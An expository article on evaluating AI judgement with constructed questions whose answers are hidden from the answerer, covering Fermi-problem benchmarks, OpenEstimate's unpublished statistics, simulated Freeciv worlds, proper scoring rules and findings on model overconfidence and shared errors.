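# Testing open-ended judgement with constructed questions whose answers are known

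## Questions that look open but have a computable answer

Researchers usually test AI systems on questions whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks that come with tests. Much of the advice people most want can't be checked this way. Nobody can look up which of two research strategies will work better, or whether a plan for keeping a powerful AI system under control is sound, and events settle such questions only years after the decision, if at all. One response is to write questions that seem to call for the same kind of open-ended judgement but have a correct answer that can be found by calculation or simulation. The question writer withholds that answer from whoever takes the test.

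Suppose two language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) give different advice on a strategic question, and one of them does better on ordinary tests. If nobody can mark the answers, it is hard to tell whether that model also gives more reliable advice. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied this problem in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, focusing on systems that outperform people, whose answers human judges can't reliably mark. They proposed looking for contradictions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then get worse, which is impossible. A contradiction proves that there is a mistake somewhere, but finding none proves little, because a system can be consistent and still be wrong.

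### Expert agreement and persuasiveness

Agreement with a panel of experts, the natural substitute for an answer key, doesn't show that a model's judgement is right, because the model and the experts may share the same biases. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) make this point in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* about earlier work that found a 52% correlation between language models' evaluations of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. Experts in strategy also lack a strong record. In a tournament that Csaszar and colleagues ran on 30 live crowdfunding projects, managers' and investors' rankings had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45 with the eventual order of success (1 would be a perfect ordering, 0 no relation), while the best model reached 0.74. Grading that model by its agreement with the humans would have penalised it for disagreeing with them even where it was right.

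Evidence on AI persuasion suggests that asking people how convincing they find an answer would be worse than using experts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss political issues with 19 models, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate.

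In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured the problem more directly by using quiz questions with known answers. They assigned each persuader, human or AI, to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and paid the human persuaders for success. When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers followed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.61% of the time and humans 85.13% of the time. For wrong answers, the figures were 45.67% and 35.36%. The model's advantage over paid humans was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer.

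Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but newer systems are no less persuasive. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did. A panel of specialists may be harder to mislead than the participants in such experiments, but without an answer key there is no way to check that either.

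### Proxy questions and their targets

A *proxy question* requires open-ended judgement from an answerer who doesn't know the answer, though the question's builder does. It stands in for a *target question*, a real question that usually has no answer key. *Ground truth* is the answer used to score a judgement. *Transfer* is the degree to which performance on proxy questions predicts performance on target questions. For example, whether a civilisation in a computer game will still hold its capital in a hundred turns might be a proxy for whether a real government will survive the decade. The builder can make the game question as hard and unclear as she likes, but that alone does not ensure transfer.

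Hidden answers come from four main sources, and the simplest is arithmetic on stated facts. A *Fermi problem* asks for a rough quantity that the answerer must reach by breaking it into parts and estimating each. One example from *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) asks how many litres of water a school uses in a week. The stated facts are 7 days, 18 litres per student per day and 516 students, and a short program multiplies them to give 65,016 litres. An answerer who does not see these facts has to work out which quantities to multiply and estimate each one. The computed answer can be wrong if the facts are wrong, and Kalyan and colleagues warn that theirs are not always accurate.

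A builder can also compute an answer from data that nobody has tabulated. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) filters large datasets on health, companies and jobs by randomly chosen conditions and asks for averages within the remaining group, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level in a given range. These particular averages have probably never appeared in print, which guards against *contamination*, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. Contamination would let a model recall the answers instead of using judgement.

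In a third kind of construction, the builder chooses a probability model and writes the evidence to fit it. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a training case about an Olympic swimmer accused of doping. The story is based on a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by stated probabilities, from which software computes how likely anything is given the evidence so far. The probability of cheating is 2.33% for a competitor when nothing else is known. It is 32.41% after this swimmer's first sample tests positive and 95.79% after the second, then drops to 49.24% when her doctor confirms that she took a medicine known to trigger false positives. Because the correct answer is a probability, a marker can compare the answerer's belief with it without waiting for a verdict. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same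 idea to bare tables of labelled examples, built so that both the correct belief and the best action follow from how the builder generated the data.

The remaining source is a simulated world. The builder runs the world up to some point, shows the answerer a report on it, and then lets it continue. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game and also records information that no player sees, such as how aggressive each civilisation's controlling program is, so that questions about hidden character can be answered from the log.

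Simulation also allows *intervention questions*, about what would happen if one thing in the world were different. Li and colleagues load a saved game, change a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, run the game forward, and compare the result with a rerun without the change. They also make *placebo edits*, changes that should have little or no effect, to catch answerers who react to any announcement of a change.

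A single run of a simulation produces one random outcome among the many that the rules allow, so even a forecaster who understood the game completely would get some outcomes wrong. The best possible score given this randomness is the *noise ceiling*. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs, since that frequency would be close to the true probability.

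### Compared with waiting for real events

Forecasting tournaments avoid this construction by asking about real events and waiting for the outcomes. Lee and colleagues list the drawbacks of this approach. Outcomes take weeks or months to arrive, and rare events supply few examples. Only one history happens, so nobody can score a claim about what a different policy would have caused. The delay grows with the *horizon*, the time between the evidence and the moment being forecast, and strategic questions tend to have long horizons. Using past events removes the delay but brings back contamination, since a model may have read about the outcomes.

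Real events still have one large advantage over constructed questions, because nobody has to decide how the world works before asking about them. Csaszar and colleagues object that business simulations test performance against known payoffs, whereas foresight concerns outcomes that are uncertain to everyone, including the examiner.

### Scoring a judgement that comes as a probability

Good judgement on an uncertain question is a matter of degree, so most of these tests ask for probabilities. The oldest check on these probabilities is *calibration*, the agreement between how confident the answerer is and how often they are right. If a forecaster says 70% ten times and the event happens seven times, those forecasts are well calibrated. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecast can be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. In a town where it rains on 30% of days,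 someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The *Brier score* also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, because (0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. A forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would therefore have done better by always answering 50%.

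According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier devised his score in 1950 so that forecasters could not gain by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. For example, a forecaster might believe that an event has a 70% chance and be deciding what probability to report. The last column shows the average of the two possible scores, weighted by that belief.

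| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Whatever a forecaster believes, stating it honestly gives her the lowest expected penalty. If she believes b and states p, the expected penalty is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when she states what she believes. A rule with this property is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. The unsquared gap between p and y doesn't have this property. At a belief of 70%, the honest answer would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a false claim of certainty only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The formula also gives the noise ceiling. If the true chance is 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an average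 penalty of 0.21.

Many strategic questions ask for a number rather than a yes or no. A *quantile forecast* answers them with values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. A forecaster asked how many cities a civilisation will hold might give 8, 11, 15, 20 and 30 as her 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% values. This means she thinks 15 is as likely to be too high as too low, and that there is a one in ten chance of more than 30 cities. The usual penalty for a single quantile, the *pinball loss*, depends on both the size and the direction of the error. If the outcome is 20, her 90% value of 30 was 10 too high, and the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the outcome is 40, the same value was 10 too low, and the penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9. She minimises her expected penalty by choosing a 90% value that she believes the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below.

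The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, marks a forecast of the whole distribution. Pick any threshold and the forecast implies a probability that the quantity will be at or below it, which the outcome then proves right or wrong, so that a Brier score follows. CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold. In symbols, with F(x) the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than x and y the actual outcome,

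CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where the bracketed 1 stands for 1 when x is at least y and for 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds on 10 cities or 20, and the answer is 20. At every threshold between 10 and 20 she had said 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25, and the stretch is 10 cities wide, so her CRPS is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Had the answer been 30, she would have paid that 2.5 and another 10 for the stretch from 20 to 30, where she had been certain and wrong, making 12.5. Lower is again better. CRPS is strictly proper too, and in practice researchers often approximate it by averaging the pinball losses of five quantiles and doubling the result.

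All proper scoring rules rank a perfect forecaster first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding which errors matter.

### What a proxy score could be evidence of

The most modest claim that a general score on proxy questions might support is that *rankings* carry over, so a system that beats another on the proxies would also beat it on the target questions. Li and colleagues make a claim of this type when they report that scores in their game worlds correlate with leaderboards for real-world forecasting. This correlation could arise because capable models do well on everything, in which case a proxy would add nothing to a *general-capability index*, a single score per model that combines many benchmarks. Li and colleagues reply that their scores match real forecasting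 more closely than they match such an index.

A claim about *absolute reliability*, meaning how good a system's answers are and so how far someone should rely on them, is much harder to support. Renda and colleagues found that the estimates of the six models they studied in 2025 were about as informative as five samples from the underlying data. That figure applies to averages of health and company records. Carrying it over to a question of strategy assumes that the two are equally hard for the same system, and a ranking can be entirely right even when every score in it is far too high. Reference points help somewhat, though those in *CivWorldBench* still describe performance in a game. The best unaided model got 29% of the way from the floor to the estimated noise ceiling, and a model with software tools and a manual of the game got 51%, so the shortfall was not all bad luck.

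A proxy can also *expose a specific fault*. On the intervention questions of Li and colleagues, an answerer who predicts that a change will have no effect scores 0, and nine of eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting. They moved their forecasts as much after placebo edits as after real ones, which identifies the fault as over-reaction. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that when growth is accelerating but may collapse, more capable models set their 90% values too high at long horizons. Yes-or-no questions at a single threshold can miss this error entirely. Of the uses of a proxy, finding faults depends least on how closely the proxy resembles the target, because a clear failure in an artificial setting shows that the system can fail in that way. It doesn't show how often the system does so elsewhere, but researchers can sometimes check that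 against real data once they know what to look for.

Eight cases show how these ideas have been applied. Fermi problems, unpublished statistics and written case files involve no simulated world. Two American research programmes, Ground Truth at the defence research agency DARPA and FOCUS at its intelligence counterpart IARPA, tested human experts on simulated societies. *ForecastBench-Sim* and a set of simulated epidemics tested language models on futures that the builders had already generated, and work on simulated businesses can be compared with forecasts about real ones.

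## Fermi estimation problems as a test of judgement

Interviewers and science competitions have long used Fermi problems, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for making good estimates from very little data. These problems are among the easiest proxy questions to build because they need no simulation or new data.

To estimate how many jelly beans fill a bucket, one can divide the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean. A household bucket might hold 10 litres, or 10,000 cubic centimetres. Loose beans leave gaps, so suppose they fill 65% of that space, and suppose each bean takes up 2 cubic centimetres. The estimate is then

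10,000 × 0.65 ÷ 2 = 3,250 beans.

This question is in Kalyan and colleagues' dataset, with a reference answer of about 5,583. Their solution uses a 19-litre bucket and beans of 3.4 cubic centimetres, and it ignores the gaps between beans. Every part of the estimate above differs from theirs, but the result is within a factor of two of their answer.

Taking base-10 logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the errors in the parts add up to the error in the answer. An error of 1 on this scale is a factor of ten, or one *order of magnitude*, and an error of 0.3 is about a factor of two.

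| Part | Estimate | Reference | Effect on the answer (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the bucket | 10 litres | 19 litres | −0.28 |
| Share of the space filled | 0.65 | 1 | −0.19 |
| Volume of a bean | 2 cm³ | 3.4 cm³ | +0.23 |
| Number of beans | 3,250 | 5,583 | −0.24 |

Making the beans too small raised the answer and cancelled part of the other two errors. Some cancellation is normal when the errors in the parts are independent. If their typical sizes on a log scale are s₁, s₂, …, the typical size of the total error is √(s₁² + s₂² + …). For example, if four factors are each typically wrong by a factor of two, or 0.3 on a base-10 log scale, the typical total error is √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6, or a factor of four. If all four errors go in the same direction, they add up to 1.2, or a factor of 16. Breaking a question into parts therefore works best when the parts are easier to estimate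 than the whole and their errors don't all go in the same direction.

### The 2021 benchmark

Kalyan and colleagues built two datasets of these puzzles to test AI. One, REALFP, contains 928 problems and their answers from websites, quizzes and Fermi competitions. Expert annotators added supporting facts to each problem and a short program that computes the answer from them. A typical program has two sub-questions, but 176 problems need longer chains of up to ten.

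The researchers generated the other dataset, SYNTHFP, automatically. They wrote 12 templates, such as "How many x fit in y?", each with a formula, here the volume of y divided by the volume of x. They made 10,000 problems by filling the templates from a database of about 500 objects with recorded lengths, weights, volumes and other properties. About half the problems have an extra step because the database gives one object's size in terms of another's, such as the area of Indianapolis as a multiple of the area of Nauru.

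For scoring, Kalyan and colleagues adapted a rule from Fermi competitions, which deduct a third of the marks for each order of magnitude by which an answer is wrong:

score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(guess ÷ answer)| ÷ 3)

If the true value is 1,000,000, a guess of 300,000 is off by 0.52 on the log scale and scores about 0.83. A guess of 100,000,000 is off by 2 and scores 0.33. Any guess off by a factor of a thousand or more scores 0, so the rule doesn't distinguish an error of a factor of a thousand from one of a factor of a million.

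Kalyan and colleagues set the problems under three conditions. In the easiest, the model received the question with exactly the facts it needed. In another, it received 20 facts, most of them taken from similar questions as distractors. In the full version it received only the question. They trained T5, a language model from Google, either to give a number directly or to write a program whose result would be the answer. These are its best average scores on REALFP across three choices of training data:

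| What T5 received | Direct answer | Result of its program |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the relevant facts | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| The question and 20 facts, including distractors | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| The question only | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Answering "1,000" to every question scores 0.22, so T5 did no better than a fixed guess when it was given only the question. The best system in the full version was a small regression model that predicted a number from the question's wording. It scored 0.32, which corresponds to an error of about two orders of magnitude.

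Practice on the synthetic problems helped T5 very little with the real ones. After training on SYNTHFP alone, it scored 0.84 on further SYNTHFP questions without any facts, but only 0.13 on REALFP. The regression model gained more from the same training and reached 0.29. T5 was an early language model, so this result is weak evidence about current systems. Still, transfer failed between two sets of Fermi problems, which are much more alike than a Fermi problem and a question of strategy.

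Later models scored higher. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, gave 556 REALFP questions without supporting facts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and to Meta's Llama 3 70B. With no extra instructions, the three models scored 0.40, 0.47 and 0.44. Detailed instructions raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.50, the highest in the study, which corresponds to an error of a factor of about 30. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

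Liu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 sort the questions by whether they were clear, neutral and concise. With the most detailed instructions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on the questions that met these criteria and 0.35 on the rest. The other two models also did better on the clear questions, but their published scores for the two groups don't average to their overall scores, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Unclear questions are also likely to have less reliable reference answers, which may explain some of the difference.

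### How far the reference answers can be trusted

Many of REALFP's reference answers are Fermi estimates. The reference solution for the number of people airborne over Europe at any moment multiplies 1,270,000, the number airborne worldwide, by 6.7%, Europe's share of the world's land. The result, 85,090, assumes that air traffic is spread evenly over land, with none over the oceans. The solution for the number of cigarettes smoked throughout history multiplies one year's sales, 6.9 trillion, by the 157 years since cigarettes first went on sale. If sales had grown steadily from nothing to that level, the total would be half as large.

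SYNTHFP's answers follow exactly from its formulas and database but can still be wrong for the questions as worded. The template for "How many basketballs fit in a school bus?" divides the volume of the bus by the volume of a basketball, without allowing for the gaps between the balls or for the seats.

These errors matter little when a model is wrong by two orders of magnitude, but they can change how strong models rank. Suppose loose beans leave a third of the bucket empty. With the reference sizes for the bucket and the bean, the correct count would be about 3,700. A model that gave this answer would score 0.94, while one that ignored the gaps would score 1. If the reference answers are typically wrong by a factor of three, a model that gave every true value would average about 0.84. Differences between models near that level would partly reflect how closely each one follows the annotators'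 shortcuts.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, looked for mistakes in the answer key by comparing it with the answers of 15 models. They flagged 29 of 529 questions, those where the models largely agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of more than 30. Four of these had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. The method can't find smaller errors, such as a factor of two or three, which are the ones that would affect a comparison of strong models. It also can't find questions where the models and the key share a mistake.

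### Whether stated ranges contain the answer

A single number doesn't show how sure the answerer is. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) therefore had models answer with a range, using a benchmark called FermiEval. They took 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and used half for testing. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10¹³ for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give a lower and an upper power of ten that would contain the answer with a stated probability, such as 90% or 99%.

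Across the small, inexpensive models that Epstein and colleagues tested, the 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. For example, the 90% ranges from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

A model could capture every answer by giving enormous ranges, so Epstein and colleagues used a score that also penalises width. On the log scale, the penalty is

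(upper − lower) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance by which the answer falls outside the range),

where α is the probability of a miss that the model claims to accept, such as 0.01 for a 99% range. Suppose the answer is 10⁶. A 99% range from 10³ to 10⁵ has a width of 2 and misses by 1, so its penalty is 2 + 200 = 202. A range from 10² to 10⁷ has a penalty of only 5. At 90% confidence the same miss would add 20 instead of 200. GPT-4o-mini's average penalty for its 99% ranges was 238.

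Epstein and colleagues reduced this to 109 with *conformal prediction*. They measured how far the answers to the 500 training questions fell outside the model's ranges, found the extra width needed to cover 99% of the answers, and widened every range on the test questions by that amount. The widened ranges captured close to the stated share of answers. The method requires known answers to the old questions and assumes that the new questions come from the same pool. On a question of strategy, an adviser could at best take a correction from proxy questions and assume that the model is equally overconfident about both.

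GPT-4o-mini's ranges also became more reliable when Epstein and colleagues built them from the probabilities it assigned to each possible power of ten as the start of its reply, instead of asking it to state a range. These ranges contained the answer 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from how the model turns what it has learned into a stated range.

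Newer and larger models are also overconfident, at least on a related task. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% ranges for population statistics similar to those that Renda and colleagues use. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help. These percentages are not comparable with FermiEval's, because FermiEval's ranges run between whole powers of ten, which is much wider than the range most people would give for a population average.

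### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

When several people guess a quantity, their average is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, because some guess too high and others too low. If language models behaved the same way, a user could make up for unreliable judgement by asking several models, or one model several times. Fermi problems are a good test of this because each error has a measurable size and direction.

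Suppose the true answer to a question is 10⁶. If one model answers 10⁷ and another answers 10⁵, the average of their logarithms is 6, which is exactly right. Now suppose both models share a misconception that raises their answers by 1.5 on the log scale. Each also has its own error, +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other, so they answer 10⁸ and 10⁷. The average is 10^7.5, or about 32 million. Averaging has removed the individual errors, but the result is still too high by a factor of 32, which is worse than the second model's answer alone. Adding more models with the same misconception would not help.

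Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much of a model's error is shared across its attempts at the same question. They collected 2.51 million answers to the 529 REALFP questions from 15 downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most models answered each question about 350 times. The researchers split each error into the model's average error on that question and the attempt's difference from that average. For the median model, the average error accounted for 90.6% of the variation in error, so asking again mostly produced the same mistake.

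A standard formula converts this share, written ρ, into the number of independent answers that a group of N answers is worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1.

Combining thirty answers from one model therefore reduced the typical error only slightly, by a median of 1.7% across the models and by 5.4% at most. If each model's answers to a question had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

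Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. The average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme quantities. All 15 models pulled estimates towards the middle, overestimating quantities below a million and underestimating those above a billion. But this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated on each question, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause of the rest. The models may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, or they may misread the questions in the same way. Mistakes in the answer key also contribute, but removing the 29 suspect questions reduced the typical error shared across models by only about 5%.

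Combining different models helped somewhat more than repeating one. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the same models had when each one's repeated answers were averaged separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than repeated answers from the single most accurate model. Anyone who knew which model that was would have done at least as well using it alone, but this is difficult to find out when a question has no answer key.

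Discussion made the models agree without making them much more accurate. In groups of five copies of the same model, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. Their disagreement fell by 93%, while the error they shared was almost unchanged. Models that revised without seeing other answers improved by at least as much. A user who saw only the final answers might take their near-unanimity as confirmation, although most of the original error remained.

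Averaging works when a model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) found that the median of several answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer on tasks such as guessing how many marbles fit in a cup. Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated 15 of their questions. For one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, combining thirty answers reduced the error by 21.7%. Its average error accounted for only 19% of the variation on these questions, so most of its error was random and could cancel out.

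Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test the largest commercial models, and they switched off extended reasoning in the models that offered it. The largest models and those using extended reasoning may share fewer errors, although earlier studies cited in the paper found that more capable models make more similar mistakes on tests with fixed answer choices.

### Decomposition, scale and the rest of judgement

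Fermi problems are supposed to test whether an answerer can break a question into sensible parts, but the usual score depends only on the final number. To estimate how many people are airborne over Europe, T5 multiplied "10,000 people airborne" by "10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000, which scored 0.98 because it is close to the reference answer. On the jelly bean question, T5 set up the right division, but its volumes were so inaccurate that it got 10 beans and scored almost zero. Marking the decomposition would require someone to read the working, and the same question can be broken up in many acceptable ways.

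An experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič suggests that the weaker models fail at decomposition. They asked a group of five models to list the factors and let a calculator do the multiplication. Although this removed arithmetic slips, the group's error grew by about half an order of magnitude. The share of individual answers off by more than a factor of a hundred rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The researchers concluded that the models were choosing the wrong factors, and that multiplying several bad factors can produce a larger error than making one bad guess.

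The final number is better evidence of a sense of scale, meaning the ability to tell roughly how large things are and whether a result is plausible. FermiEval also tests whether the answerer knows how uncertain to be. Each of these abilities is useful in strategic work, where plans often depend on a cost or quantity that nobody has measured.

Fermi problems leave much of strategic judgement untested, because each has a fixed answer that doesn't depend on what anyone does next. The answerer doesn't have to revise a belief as evidence arrives, choose between courses of action or predict how an opponent will respond. An official planning an arms treaty could use a Fermi estimate to work out how many inspectors the treaty would need, but would also have to judge whether the other government would let them in. That depends on the government's aims and on what it expects the treaty's other members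 to do.

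## Estimates of statistics that nobody has published

Renda and colleagues calculated the answers to the questions in *OpenEstimate* from records of real people, companies and jobs, whereas the reference answers to many Fermi problems are rough estimates. One question is how much money has been raised, on average, by companies that are based outside the US, employ more than ten people and aren't in the tech industry. Anyone with the data can check the average, but a language model is unlikely to have memorised it because the group is so unusual.

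### From a dataset to a hidden number

The benchmark has 178 of these statistics from three datasets. NHANES, a US government health survey, supplies 74, including average cholesterol. PitchBook, a commercial database on company financing, supplies 61, and a collection of job advertisements from Glassdoor supplies 43. Nineteen of the 178 are averages over a whole dataset. The others cover groups defined by one condition (53), two (60) or three (46).

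A program picks the conditions at random from values that occur in the data. It skips any group that has too few records or whose average is too close to that of the whole dataset. The two averages must differ by at least 5% and by more than the *standard error*, the amount by which the average of a group that size typically varies by chance. Without this filter, the overall average would be a good answer to many of the questions.

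One of the researchers' examples is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adults in the survey weigh 82 kg on average, and that the 64 who meet all three conditions average 93 kg, with a standard deviation of 22 kg. The standard error for the group is 22 ÷ √64 = 2.75 kg. The program keeps the group because the 11 kg gap between the two averages is larger than the standard error and is 13% of the overall average. The model is given only a description of the group and the unit of measurement, and the hidden answer is 93 kg.

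### Stating and scoring a belief

The model has to answer with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing any data. It chooses the distribution's shape and parameters. The models chose bell-shaped normal distributions, beta distributions (which suit proportions) or lognormal distributions (which suit quantities with a few very large values, such as company valuations). The instructions emphasise that the prior should describe uncertainty about the group's average, so a model that is confident about the average should give a narrow prior even though individual weights might range from 50 to 150 kg.

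Suppose the model answers with a normal distribution centred on 88 kg, with a standard deviation of 4 kg. Its central estimate is 5 kg too low. Renda and colleagues compare this error with the typical error from averaging the records of five random members of the group, which is about 7.9 kg here. The model's *error ratio* is therefore 5 ÷ 7.9 = 0.64. A ratio below 1 means that the model's error was smaller than the typical error of a five-person sample.

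The researchers use CRPS in the same way to score the whole distribution. In this example, the model's CRPS is about 3.1 kg, compared with an average of about 5.6 kg for the five-person samples, a ratio of 0.57. They check calibration by dividing each prior into four equally likely parts, with boundaries in this example at 85.3, 88 and 90.7 kg. The true value of 93 kg falls in the top part. If the priors are well calibrated, each part will contain about a quarter of the true values over many questions.

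They also test whether the prior is useful to someone who already has a little data. Bayes' rule combines the two, and with normal distributions the result is a weighted average in which each estimate's weight is 1 divided by its variance. If the five people in the sample weigh 99 kg on average, the combined estimate is

(88 ÷ 4² + 99 ÷ 9.8²) ÷ (1 ÷ 4² + 1 ÷ 9.8²) ≈ 89.6 kg.

This is closer to 93 kg than either estimate alone. But if the model had given a standard deviation of 1 kg, the combined estimate would have been 88.1 kg and the sample would have made almost no difference. Overconfidence can therefore make the combined estimate worse even when the central estimate is reasonable.

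### Results for the original models

Renda and colleagues tested six models, all now old. The table gives the CRPS ratios for five of them. A ratio above 1 means the model did worse than a sample of five records.

| Model | Companies | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
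| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |

The sixth model, the small Llama 3 8B, got the units wrong and had ratios of up to 19.17. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best overall.

The paper's main finding, that a model's prior is worth about five samples, seems too high for the job data. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a ratio of 2.42 means the prior is worth very roughly 5 ÷ 2.42² ≈ 0.9 job advertisements. The same calculation gives between three and four people for o4-mini's health estimates.

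The ratios depend partly on how much the members of a group differ, so they don't show that the models had better information about company funding than about salaries. If similar jobs offer similar pay, five advertisements give a good estimate that is hard to beat. Five companies give a much poorer estimate of average funding if a few companies raise far more than the rest.

For o4-mini, the researchers also counted how often its estimate was closer to the truth than the sample's, both alone and in combination with the sample:

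| Data | Records in sample | o4-mini alone closer | o4-mini plus sample closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Jobs | 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Health | 5 | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| Health | 30 | 37.8% | 50.4% |
| Companies | 5 | 50.8% | 69.6% |
| Companies | 30 | 50.8% | 81.6% |

On health, o4-mini's estimate alone was closer to the truth than an estimate from five people's records about three times out of four, but its average CRPS was worse, so it must have made some large or overconfident errors. A prior can be useful even when it is poor by itself. On the job data, adding such a prior to the sample usually improved the estimate. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) reports a similar benefit in statistical models of side effects in clinical trials. With priors from a language model, models fitted to 80% of the data did at least as well as a standard method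 using all of it.

All the models tended to overestimate, and their priors for health and company statistics were too narrow. For companies, even the best models captured 80% of the true values only within three standard deviations of the centre, compared with about 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. A model's narrower priors were usually more accurate in the health data, but not reliably so for jobs or companies, so a user couldn't tell from the stated confidence which of those estimates to trust.

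Renda and colleagues had GPT-4o and o4-mini state the parameters of the distribution directly, give five percentiles, or give a mean and a standard deviation. Accuracy and calibration changed little with the method, the general instructions or the amount of reasoning. In *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024) tried a more elaborate method on similar questions, such as the price of Airbnb listings in Newark. The model proposed relevant variables and constraints on how they were related, and a program fitted a probability distribution to them. This did about as well as asking the model directly.

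### Evidence from 2026 models

Hobor and colleagues asked newer models for ranges for population statistics and found that they still have trouble with this kind of uncertainty. Results look better on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores models' confidence in answers that are either right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each had a Brier score of 0.103, compared with 0.251 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Part of this improvement comes from getting more answers right, and a human tester was still better calibrated than any of the models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper 2026 model, scored 0.367, which is worse than assigning 50% confidence to every answer.

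Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly each of several features affects an outcome, such as the price of a home. They used the answers as priors, or starting points, for a statistical model fitted to as few as 20 cases. On four main datasets, they compared the result with the best standard method that used no advice from a language model. The priors clearly helped on one dataset, reducing the typical prediction error by 5.8%. They helped marginally on two and increased the average error on the fourth. In a wider test on 18 other problems, they helped on six and did harm on four.

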